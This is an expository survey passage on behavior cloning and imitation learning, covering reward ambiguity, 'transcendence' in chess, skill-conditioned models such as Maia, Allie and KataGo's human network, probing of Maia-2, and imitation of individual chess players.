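A person who wants $R$ and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and acts against that goal just as reliably. The second description is only slightly longer than the first, so a preference for simpler descriptions hardly helps us choose between them.

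The argument about simplicity depends on two premises that are less certain than the proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the sensible explanation would be the shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify many biases in detail and because people disagree about what is rational. If the conjecture were false, simplicity might leave the sensible explanation among the leading candidates, but it would not rule out the reversed one.

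People constantly judge each other's aims, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behavior, such as what a person is likely to want. Weak assumptions may be enough in practice. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the reversed pair. The result therefore doesn't rule out inferring goals from video, but any method that does so relies on an assumption about competence, even if its designers don't state it.

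Consider a player who has enough wood for a crafting table but makes one on only 20% of the occasions when it would be possible. A common assumption in this field is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Let making the table be worth $r$ to the player and doing something else be worth 0, and let $\beta$ measure how reliably the player picks the better option. Then

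$$P(\text{table})=\frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r}+1}=0.2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\beta r=\log 0.25\approx-1.39$$

The recordings determine only the product of $\beta$ and $r$. If $\beta$ is positive, $r$ must be negative, and the player prefers doing something else, such as exploring, and usually succeeds at it. Alternatively, the player wants a table but keeps closing the menu by mistake, in which case $r$ is positive and $\beta$ is negative. A method that assumes noisy rationality with a positive $\beta$ allows only the first explanation, so it treats every systematic failure as a preference.

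The distinction doesn't matter for behavior cloning, because both accounts give the table the same 20% probability, so the loss and the cloned policy are the same. It matters when someone wants to keep a person's aims but improve their skill, or to remove unskilled players from the data. Removing everyone who made few tables would discard players who were exploring as well as those who tried to make a table and failed. Training on goals taken from later frames makes the opposite assumption, that everyone succeeded at whatever they ended up doing. Captions like those in the VPT videos can help tell the two kinds of player apart if people who say they are going to make a table usually want one.

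## When the composite outperforms every contributor

A policy that matches none of its demonstrators can also be better than all of them. Chess is a good test of this because everyone is trying to win and ratings measure how well they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the games of weak players and found that some played better than anyone in the data.

Their definition compares average rewards. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that a policy $f$ earns over a set of test situations. If the demonstrators have policies $f_1$ to $f_k$ and the network learns $\hat f$, transcendence means that

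$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

### Why exact imitation is not enough

Zhang and colleagues analyze an ideal learner with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. They assume that all demonstrators face the same situations and supply equal shares of the data. Behavior cloning then yields the plain average of the demonstrators' probabilities. Expected reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by rewards, so it averages in the same way:

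$$R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

An exact imitator can at most match the best demonstrator, and only if all the demonstrators are equally good (their Proposition 1).

The proof treats each decision separately. For whole episodes, the same limit applies to the ideal history-conditioned policy, because its episodes have the same distribution as those of demonstrators drawn at random. A memoryless policy can fall outside this limit by doing worse than every demonstrator, as it did in the corridor with traffic both ways, or by doing better than every demonstrator. Suppose one player can open wooden doors but pushes forever at iron ones without opening them, while another player does the reverse. Neither can get through a building with one door of each kind. A memoryless policy that weights the two players equally does the right thing half the time at each door, so it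 needs two attempts per door on average and always gets through.

### Lower temperature as a vote

Sampling at temperature τ replaces the network's probabilities $p(y)$ with

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling at temperature τ = 1 leaves the policy's action probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice, which always takes the most probable action. Proposition 2 in *Transcendence* states that if greedy choice beats the best demonstrator, so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

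Suppose three chess players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise make an error that neither of the others makes. In the pooled data, the best move appears 40% of the time and each error 20%.

| Temperature | Best move | Each private error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Greedy choice always picks the best move, even though each player finds it less than half the time. But if all three players share the same error, that error makes up 60% of the data, so greedy choice always picks it and does worse than any of the players. If only two share it, the error and the best move each make up 40% of the data.

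Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, but pooling the probabilities splits each player's vote among the moves they play. In the example, the best move wins because it is the only one the players have in common. If each player instead cast one vote for the move they play most often, the best move would get no votes, because each player makes an error no other player makes more often than they find the best move. A greedy copy of any single player would always make that player's error.

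A policy can outperform its contributors even when there is only one. Proposition 3 covers a single expert who sometimes picks an action at random. If a player finds the best of 30 moves 10% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the others, each of those has a probability of about 3%, so greedy choice always picks the best move. Proposition 4 covers specialists who are each perfect in their own share of the situations and choose at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and 30 moves, the best move has a probability of 13% in every situation and each other move 3%, so greedy choice is again always right. Both results depend on mistakes being spread evenly over the alternatives.

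Policies that generate actions from noise have no such temperature setting, but they can draw several samples and keep the most frequent action. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), voting this way over eight samples solved 63.8% of chess puzzles, compared with 56.0% for a single sample. Stopping generation after one step solved 62.5% with a small fraction of the computation.

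### Networks trained on weak chess players

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023 and trained 50-million-parameter networks on only games whose players were rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received the text of the games, without ratings or a view of the board. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 1.5 down to 0.001.

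At the lowest temperature, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) gives the mean Lichess rating as 1525, with only 5% of players below 1000. The network trained on players up to 1000 therefore learned from some of the weakest players on the site but played at close to the average level. Low temperature also suppresses the network's own errors, but removing those alone would only bring it back to the level of the players it imitates, and it finished far above the best of them.

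To see where the improvement came from, the team took 100 games that the first network had played at temperature 0.001. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 from the same position. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning was 2.15 percentage points higher on average for the low-temperature moves. Most of this difference came from large gains in a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders. The low-temperature move was Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1. Since the vote usually didn't pick the best move, it helped largely by avoiding terrible ones.

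This comparison keeps the earlier moves of each game fixed, so it leaves out a second possible benefit. Karvonen's experiments suggest that a chess network plays worse when the game so far looks like the work of weak players. Avoiding early blunders would make the game look like the work of stronger players, and the network might then predict stronger moves for the rest of it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. They tested this by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. As they expected, moves varied most in the data from players rated up to 1000 and least in the data from players rated up to 1500.

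The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Players may choose different moves because they have different tastes as well as because they make different errors, and the measure covers few middlegame positions because most occur only once. All three networks were also the same size and had to track the board from text alone, so perhaps none could play much above 1500 whatever its data, which would produce the same pattern.

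### Bots that play above their training population

Maia, a family of chess bots from 2020, is a separate test using networks that do see the board. Each of its nine networks learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, ranging from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The bots choose greedily, always playing the move with the highest predicted probability, and do not search ahead. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each bot plays above the band it learned from. They compare playing the lowest one to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

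The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the lowest bot's Lichess rating as 1487 in blitz (fast games), and Lichess' *maia1* page has shown 1582 in classical (slow games). *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600. But *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) matched Maia networks to human opponents of different strengths, and they performed at only 1251 against players rated about 1100. The advantage over the middle of the training band is therefore between roughly 100 and 450 points.

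The bots' advantage over the players they copy seems to shrink as those players get stronger. Lichess' *maia5* page has shown a rapid rating of 1662 for the bot trained on players in the 1500s, while Lichess has listed the bot trained on players in the 1900s at only 1686 in blitz. The two ratings are not strictly comparable because they come from different formats. The bots are also unusually easy to prepare for. According to CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the networks "play the same move every time", so an opponent who finds a winning line can repeat it unless the bot's opening book varies the start. Against players rated about 2500, the Maia networks had a performance rating of 2138, although none had learned from anyone rated 2000 or more. The 1686 rating may therefore understate the top bot's strength.

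People also share many errors, and a vote cannot remove those. CSSLab (2020), the group behind the Maia bots, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so it would make the same blunder in those positions. Anderson and colleagues describe a position where the networks predict that players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500, so a committee of weaker players would choose it too.

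Voting is also a poor substitute for calculation. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduced Allie, a network trained on human games that can play at a chosen rating. Imitating players rated about 2500 against opponents of that strength, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves at temperature 1. Always choosing the most likely move raised this to 2260, which closed only about a third of the gap. With search, which ran longer in positions where people tend to think longer, it performed at 2528. A network without search may miss consequences that strong players work out, and if most of its errors come from this, pooling more people's moves will not correct them.

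### When the contributors face different situations

The theory assumes that every demonstrator acts in every situation, so each situation has several actions to count as votes. But most middlegame positions in chess, like most frames of video, occur only once. Different people's actions can then be counted together only if the network treats similar situations as the same. If it has instead memorized the recorded actions, as the policies of Chew Chia and colleagues did on small datasets, lowering the temperature only returns one person's choice.

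Differences in who acts where can also help. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop the assumption and let $g(a\mid x)$ be the share of the data in situation $x$ that comes from person $a$. For two people, they prove that the exact imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the average reward that $a$ earns in situation $x$. In words, the better person in a situation must tend to supply more of the data there. Suppose one Minecraft player succeeds at 90% of building tasks and 30% of fights, and another does the reverse. On an equal mix of the two, each succeeds 60% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the data in their own specialty, the imitator succeeds 78% of the time at temperature 1. If each supplies only 20% there, perhaps because experts finish quickly while beginners linger,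 it succeeds 42% of the time and is worse than both.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on language models that learned fictional facts from simulated writers. With 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but only about 20% when sampling at temperature 1. When the writers were specialists who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model answered almost all questions correctly, even though each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The researchers designed the writers' errors and specialties to fit the assumptions, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how common such crowds are.

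Long tasks create another difficulty. A policy that never slips soon reaches situations that its demonstrators rarely reached, because they had usually slipped by then. If a demonstrator slips on 20% of steps, only about one recording in 70,000 gets through the first 50 steps without a slip. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case, the data needed to recover the error-free version of a noisy expert from recordings grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows how often the expert slips and what the slips look like. Networks that generalize from similar situations may need far less, but the result limits what a vote can be guaranteed to achieve over an hour of Minecraft.

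### When the contributors want different things

The definition of transcendence uses one reward function for everyone, which suits chess but not games where players have different aims. Suppose that of the players who enter a Minecraft forest, 40% chop wood, 35% hunt and 25% walk on. Greedy choice picks the most common action, so the policy always chops. A test that counted wood would show an improvement over the average player, but the policy would be no better at chopping than the people who came for wood, and it would never hunt or explore. Mode seeking in training can also drop less common behaviors, but with greedy choice the network has still learned to hunt and would sometimes do so at temperature 1.

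Greedy choice can also remove actions that everyone takes occasionally. If players make a crafting table on 20% of the occasions when they could, a greedy policy that can't tell those occasions apart never makes one. This problem doesn't show up in chess because a player has to move every turn. When waiting is possible, a greedy policy can wait forever, like the cloned driver at the red light.

Pooling can be harmful even without lowering the temperature. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, give the example of two drivers, one who values speed and one who values safety. A policy trained on both may drive fast in some situations and cautiously in others, and so achieve neither aim well. They prove that in some tasks a memoryless policy cloned from such pooled data is worse than some other policy on every objective, by at least a third of the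 maximum possible score, however much data it has. Choosing the majority's action in each situation does not solve this, since the majority may favor speed on one road and caution on the next. They propose training a separate policy for each person on that person's data plus everyone's data from situations where no two people acted differently. This keeps the benefit of pooling where people agree, but it requires knowing who produced which data.

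## Skill as an input: rated players in chess and Go

Pooling loses track of which players were strong. A policy can keep strong and weak players apart if the training data include a measure of each player's skill. The network then receives the player's rating $r$ together with the situation, and at run time the user chooses the rating. The loss is the same as in ordinary behavior cloning, and its ideal solution is

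$$\pi(a\mid s,r)=\sum_k P(k\mid s,r)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

where $P(k\mid s,r)$ is demonstrator $k$'s share of the frames in situation $s$ that come from players with rating $r$. The mixture now covers only players of similar strength. In theory, it no longer matters how much of the data comes from each rating. If 99% of the games are between beginners, the ideal policy still gives an expert's probabilities when the user asks for an expert. Real networks have limited capacity, so developers of recent chess models resample the games until all rating levels have about equal weight.

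### Why rated games are a clean test

Online chess removes most of the difficulties that make Minecraft video hard to interpret. The moves are on record, the players share a goal, and each player has an Elo rating. A player whose rating is $d$ points above an opponent's has an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 800 points gives 99%.

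Chess engines can also grade each move. They evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and researchers convert the evaluation $c$ into a chance of winning. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula $1/(1+e^{-0.00368c})$. Under this formula, losing a pawn from an even position lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 41%, and losing a knight, worth about three pawns, lowers it to 25%. Researchers usually call a move a blunder if it lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

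The usual test of imitation is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's most probable move is the one the person played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the 2020 paper that introduced the Maia networks, used it to check whether a weakened engine plays like a weak person. The researchers tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version plotted in the paper matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. Even for weak players, the strongest versions were generally the best predictors. A weakened engine can therefore lose as often as a beginner while making different mistakes.

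### From nine networks to one

Each of the nine Maia networks was best at predicting the moves of players near its own rating band, with a peak accuracy between 51% and 53%. The networks for the lowest and highest bands, which are 800 points apart, chose the same move in 65% of positions, although the stronger player almost always wins across such a gap. Judging by these networks, much of the difference in skill comes from a minority of moves.

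Separate networks have to learn the game nine times over, and their predictions can jump around. One network may expect the right move in some position, the next a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that receives the rating as an input. They divided ratings into 11 categories and gave each a learned vector. The network first turns the board into a set of features. Two attention blocks, which control how strongly each feature draws on the others, then combine them. The vectors for the player, $e_a$, and the opponent, $e_o$, enter through the blocks' queries:

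$$Q=Q_{\text{position}}+(e_a\oplus e_o)\,W$$

Here ⊕ joins the two vectors end to end, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The network uses the same features for a novice and an expert but combines them differently.

Tang and colleagues represented ratings as categories rather than raw numbers because play doesn't change in proportion to rating. The single network was also more consistent across ratings than the separate Maia networks. The probability it gave the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the Maia networks. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. The Maia networks for the lowest and highest ratings disagreed much more often, 35% of the time. The test positions were different, but this suggests that some of that disagreement came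 from training the networks separately.

Categories have drawbacks of their own. Maia-2 treats players rated 1201 and 1299 as identical, and everyone above 2000 falls into one group. Allie, the chess network from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, instead learns two vectors, a weak one that stands for a rating of 500 and a strong one that stands for 3000. For a player rated $k$ it uses

$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

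A player rated 1000 gets 80% of the weak vector and 20% of the strong one, and a player rated 2500 gets the reverse. Training on games at one rating therefore also helps the network predict moves at neighboring ratings. The mixing is linear, but later layers can respond to the result nonlinearly. Allie places one such vector for each player at the start of the game and then reads the moves in order, as a language model reads words. It learned from 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. Besides the next move, it predicts how long the player will think and who will win.

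*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) keeps the interpolation but changes how the network represents the board. Its model of human play, Maia-3, gives each of the 64 squares its own token (a unit of input) and attaches the two rating vectors to every square. A learned adjustment to the attention helps the model connect related squares, such as those a rook's move apart. The input includes the current position and the seven before it. Maia-3 places its weak and strong vectors at 0 and 5000, far outside the range of human ratings, so a request for a player rated 4000 would require the network to extrapolate.

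### How well the networks predict people

Monroe and colleagues compared all four designs on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Model | Year | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

Maia-3's figure is the current best. The comparison probably understates Maia-2's performance, since Maia-2 learned from slower games. On Tang and colleagues' own test, Maia-2 beat the best single Maia network by almost two percentage points.

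An accuracy of 57% should be judged against the highest accuracy possible, which is below 100% because players choose different moves in the same position. If half of them choose one move, 30% a second and 20% a third, a perfect model matches them only half the time. Even the same person doesn't always repeat a move. Monroe and colleagues think that accuracy for weak players is close to such a ceiling, at around 50%, because weak play is simple but inconsistent. Making the network larger improved accuracy several times more for strong players, whose moves are more consistent but harder to work out.

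Accuracy also doesn't measure most of what behavior cloning learns. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, give the example of a position where eight players out of ten choose one move and two choose another. A model that assigns the moves 80% and 20% and a model that assigns them 60% and 40% both have an accuracy of 80%, but only the first matches how often the players choose each move. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the players' moves is 0.61 for the first model and 0.55 for the second. The negative logarithm of this mean is the average behavior-cloning loss.

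### Rank and historical period in Go

Go players usually have ranks instead of ratings. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks then count up, reaching 9 for the strongest amateurs. KataGo is an open-source Go program, and in July 2024 its developers released an additional network for imitating human players. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the network learned from a large number of human games across all ranks and time periods.

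The network receives the players' ranks and the date of the game. A user can ask it to play like an amateur of a given rank, from before or after it became popular to copy the openings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. For professionals, the user chooses a year between 1800 and 2023. The date helps separate skill from style, because two players of the same rank may open the game differently if they learned in different decades.

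KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows what an early version of the network predicted players of different ranks would do in one position. For 20 kyu players, it predicted that Black would simply follow White's last move with a stone beside it. For 1 dan players, it predicted moves that make good local shape, and for 9 dan players, an attack on a weak point that analysis confirmed as one of the best moves.

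Hsueh and Ikeda tested the finished network on 1,000 games for each rank. It generally predicted players best when set to their true rank or close to it, and accuracy rose from 40% for 16-kyu players to 56% for 9-dan players. People, especially weak players, often play close to the opponent's last stone, but the network tended to play much farther away. Raising the probability of nearby moves increased accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at 16 kyu and 1.5 points at 9 dan. Hsueh and Ikeda note that the network does not receive the preceding board positions, which may be part of the reason it played farther away. In chess, Monroe and colleagues similarly found that earlier positions improved predictions most for weak players.

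### Asking for an expert does not produce an expert's strength

A user who sets the rating to 2500 might expect a player of that strength. The researchers behind Allie tested this in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the opponents into 200-point bands, estimated how strongly the system had played against each group, and took the difference from the group's average rating:

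$$\text{calibration error}=|\text{system's performance rating}-\text{opponents' average rating}|$$

A perfectly calibrated system would score 50% against everyone.

| Version of Allie | Mean error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at temperature 1 | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Always plays the most probable move, rating set to 2500 | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
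| Same amount of search on every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

The version that always plays the most probable move had its rating fixed at 2500, so its large average error doesn't mean it failed to adapt to its opponents. It beat weak players almost every time, as a strong player should, but did worse than expected against players rated around 2500. The other versions imitated a player of the opponent's rating. Sampling worked well against weaker opponents but scored only 11% against the strongest, those rated above 2400.

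If the games were spread evenly over the four versions, a Maia baseline and the eight bands, each estimate would rest on about 190 games. Even a perfectly calibrated system would then show an average error of about 20 points by chance. The 49-point error of adaptive search is therefore fairly close to the lowest this experiment could have measured.

The search tries out sequences of moves and evaluates where they lead, using the network's own predictions of who will win. It tries more on moves where Allie expects a person to think longer, with $N=\lfloor c\cdot t\rfloor$ trials for a predicted thinking time $t$. The researchers set the constant $c$ so that the average was 50 trials per move, the same as in the version with a fixed amount of search. In effect, the search chooses a policy that maximizes

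$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of each move, $p$ gives the imitated player's probabilities and $\lambda$ controls how closely the policy must stay to them. This is no longer pure imitation, because it rewards good moves as well as human ones, although Allie learned its estimates from the results of human games.

Adaptive search added almost 400 points against the strongest opponents but raised overall move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The accuracy gain was larger for players above 2300, but the contrast still shows that accuracy is a poor measure of strength. Suppose a 40-move game has three critical positions, each with only one good move, and an expert finds that move 95% of the time. A network that can't calculate the consequences gives each of three plausible moves a third of the probability. This lowers its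 accuracy over the game by less than five percentage points, but it finds all three good moves less than 4% of the time, compared with 86% for the expert.

Experts choose some moves by habit and others by calculating, and a network that picks a move in one step copies the habits more easily. KataGo's developers say their network's predictions resemble a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out sequences of moves. Comments from Allie's opponents fit this. One player, rated 2038, faced the version without search and wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere" and wasn't a missed tactic.

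A network can still find strong moves without search. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network on games that the engine Leela had played against itself with search. Without searching, the network solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles with its first choice of move. Its training data recorded how Leela had divided its search among the possible moves, whereas human games record only the move played. Maia-3 doesn't search either, and its largest gains in accuracy are for strong players, but Monroe and colleagues evaluated it on predicting moves rather than on playing games.

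Strength also depends heavily on how the user selects moves from the network's predictions. Hsueh and Ikeda set KataGo's human network to predict moves at the ranks of three Go programs and played 200 games against each. At the requested strength, it should win about half. It won between 82.5% and 97.5% when it always chose its most probable move, and between 24.5% and 38.5% when it sampled at temperature 1. Hsueh and Ikeda attribute the high scores to a majority-vote effect, like the one that makes chess networks stronger than the players they imitate. They suggest that sampling does badly because the network is imperfect and one terrible move can lose a game. Temperatures between 0.8 and 1 brought the results close to 50%, but the best value differed between opponents.

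### Does an imitated novice know less?

When Maia-2 plays like a novice, it might represent the board less well, or it might represent the board equally well and choose worse moves. Jiao and colleagues call the first possibility skill-dependent knowledge encoding and the second skill-dependent knowledge externalization, in which the rating changes how the network uses its representation of the board.

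To separate the two, they kept Maia-2's weights and the positions fixed and varied only the rating, which they set to the same value for both players. They selected 1.15 million positions in which the network's first choice was a blunder at the lowest rating, then became the engine's best move at some higher rating and remained so at every rating above that. They also defined 172 chess concepts that a simple program can check from the board. Most concern a single square, such as whether the player has a piece on f6 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and king safety.

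Linear probes, one trained for each concept and rating, detected the concepts from the network's internal activity with an average accuracy of about 96%. Accuracy hardly varied with rating. For a typical concept, its standard deviation across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points, which suggests that the network's grasp of the board is not much poorer when it imitates a novice. Probes also worked on ratings other than the one they were trained on. Even those trained at the highest rating and tested at the lowest were right about 93% of the time, though the lower accuracy shows that the rating does change the internal activity somewhat.

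This result is less surprising given Maia-2's design. The rating enters only through the attention queries, after the network has turned the board into features, and each block adds its output to those features instead of replacing them. Simple facts about the board can therefore pass through largely intact, though harder judgments may not. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 in 2024, they found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to recover at high ratings than at low ones, while facts such as whether a player can capture the queen were equally easy to recover at all ratings. Jiao and colleagues excluded concepts that require looking ahead, so Maia-2 may still represent less about what will happen several moves later when it imitates a novice.

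As in Karvonen's chess experiments, successful probes did not show whether the network used the information, so Jiao and colleagues tested whether they could recover better moves from the same internal activity. They froze everything except the output layer, which converts that activity into move probabilities and makes up 8.2% of the network. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a separate copy of this layer to choose the best move at every rating.

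On positions held back from training, accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. At ratings from 1800 to 1999 it rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%, so most of the gap between imitated novices and experts disappeared. An output layer only forms weighted sums of the activity it receives, so it can't calculate much by itself. The information needed for the better moves must therefore have already been available when the network was imitating novices.

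Jiao and colleagues checked whether the new layers had merely adapted to the novice settings. They trained another set using only internal activity from the highest rating, then applied it at the lower ones. Accuracy below 1200 was still 80.0%. They also tested each layer on positions chosen for other concepts. On average, it did worse than the original layer at all ratings from 1200 up, so the retraining had not produced a generally stronger player.

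That last result also limits what we can conclude from the 82.8%. Each layer was applied only to positions in which one concept mattered and the best move dealt with it. The layer for a threatened piece on f6 could do well by learning to move or defend that piece, which is much easier than choosing a good move when the relevant concept isn't given in advance. The starting figure was low partly because the positions were selected to be ones where the network blundered at the lowest rating. The experiment shows that a simple change can recover good moves in positions of a known type, but not that the imitated novice could play a whole game like an expert.

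A second intervention did not retrain Maia-2. Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many separate features, to find the features most associated with each concept. Amplifying those features while Maia-2 chose its move raised accuracy at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The probes' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This supports the second hypothesis more directly, because strengthening information about the threat made the network more likely to respond to it. However, the researchers had again selected the concept that mattered in each position.

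The two interventions show that Maia-2, when given a novice rating, often blunders despite having the relevant information. They do not show where in the network the blunder arises. The original output layer is the same for every rating and does not receive the rating as an input, so whatever makes the model play worse at novice ratings must already be present in the activations that reach that layer.

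Behavior cloning trains a network only to match a player's moves, so the network can imitate a novice without losing knowledge that the novice lacks. Predicting the novice's mistakes may even require that knowledge, because the network may have to notice a threat to judge how likely the novice is to overlook it. Jiao and colleagues point out that this matters for anyone who uses a simulated student to learn what real students know, or who judges a model's abilities from its behavior under one setting. They have not tested whether language models work the same way.

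### What a rating band contains

The meaning of a rating or rank depends on where and when a player earned it. *Quantifying OGS's rank deflation over time*, a forum post, used KataGo's human network to estimate the strength of players on a Go server. Before the server adjusted its ranks in 2021, the estimates for many lower-ranked players were much higher than their ranks. The same rank can therefore select different groups of people in different years.

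Players with the same rating also differ in how they play. Some of these differences show up during a game, which may explain why Maia-3 is more accurate when it is given earlier positions as well as the rating. In Monroe and colleagues' tests of a smaller version, adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and adding more had no further effect. They suggest that the extra positions provide information about the player.

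Suppose half the players in a rating band are good in the middlegame and poor in the endgame, and the other half are the reverse. A policy given only the rating and the current position may in effect pick a player at random to imitate in each phase. It would then play both phases well in a quarter of its games and both badly in another quarter, though nobody in the band does either. The policy could still score 50% against opponents from that band, and it would pass a calibration test.

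## Imitating one particular person

A rating narrows the mixture to players of similar strength, but it doesn't single out any one of them. To imitate an individual, the network needs an input $k$ that identifies the person. The ideal solution is then that person's own policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s,k)=\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

Imitating one person is difficult because that person may have played only a few dozen games, while a rating band contains millions. Success is also easy to overestimate, because further training can improve a network's predictions for everyone. It is therefore useful to check whether a model of one person predicts that person better than a model of somebody else does.

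### A separate network for each player

The most direct method is to take a network that already imitates the general population and fine-tune it on one player's games. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues did this in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022) for 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games. They always started from the Maia network for the highest rating band, even for much weaker players, because the choice of starting network made little difference. On average, the fine-tuned networks predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the Maia network nearest each player's rating.

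This comparison left out the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one side), where players often repeat memorized openings. The advantage persisted late in the game, and by ply 30 only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training data, so the networks weren't just recalling what a player had done in the same position before. The fine-tuned networks did worse than ordinary Maia on other people's games, which suggests they had learned habits specific to their own player.

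The method needs a great deal of data, as a test on players with different numbers of games showed.

| Games per player | Accuracy of nearest Maia | Accuracy of fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorized those few games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

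### Many players in one network

A single network can imitate many people if each of them has a learned vector, called an identity embedding. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, trained such a network on 244 million games by 47,864 chess players. It has a fixed part, trained on everyone's games, and a set of 32 adapters, which are small learned changes to its weights. A player's "style vector" determines how strongly each adapter applies. In simplified form, a layer with fixed weights $W_0$ becomes, for player $k$,

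$$W_k=W_0+A_kB_k^{\top},\qquad A_k=\sum_i\alpha_{k,i}A_i,\quad B_k=\sum_i\alpha_{k,i}B_i$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ make up adapter $i$ and the weights $\alpha_{k,i}$ come from the style vector. The real system splits each adapter into eight parts with separate weights, so a style vector has 256 numbers. All the players share the adapters, so games by one player can improve the imitation of another who has similar habits.

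The style vectors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, with accuracy for individual players ranging from 45% to 69%. Where Omi and colleagues compared the method with separate fine-tuning, its accuracy was within 1% and it used about 1% of the computation per player.

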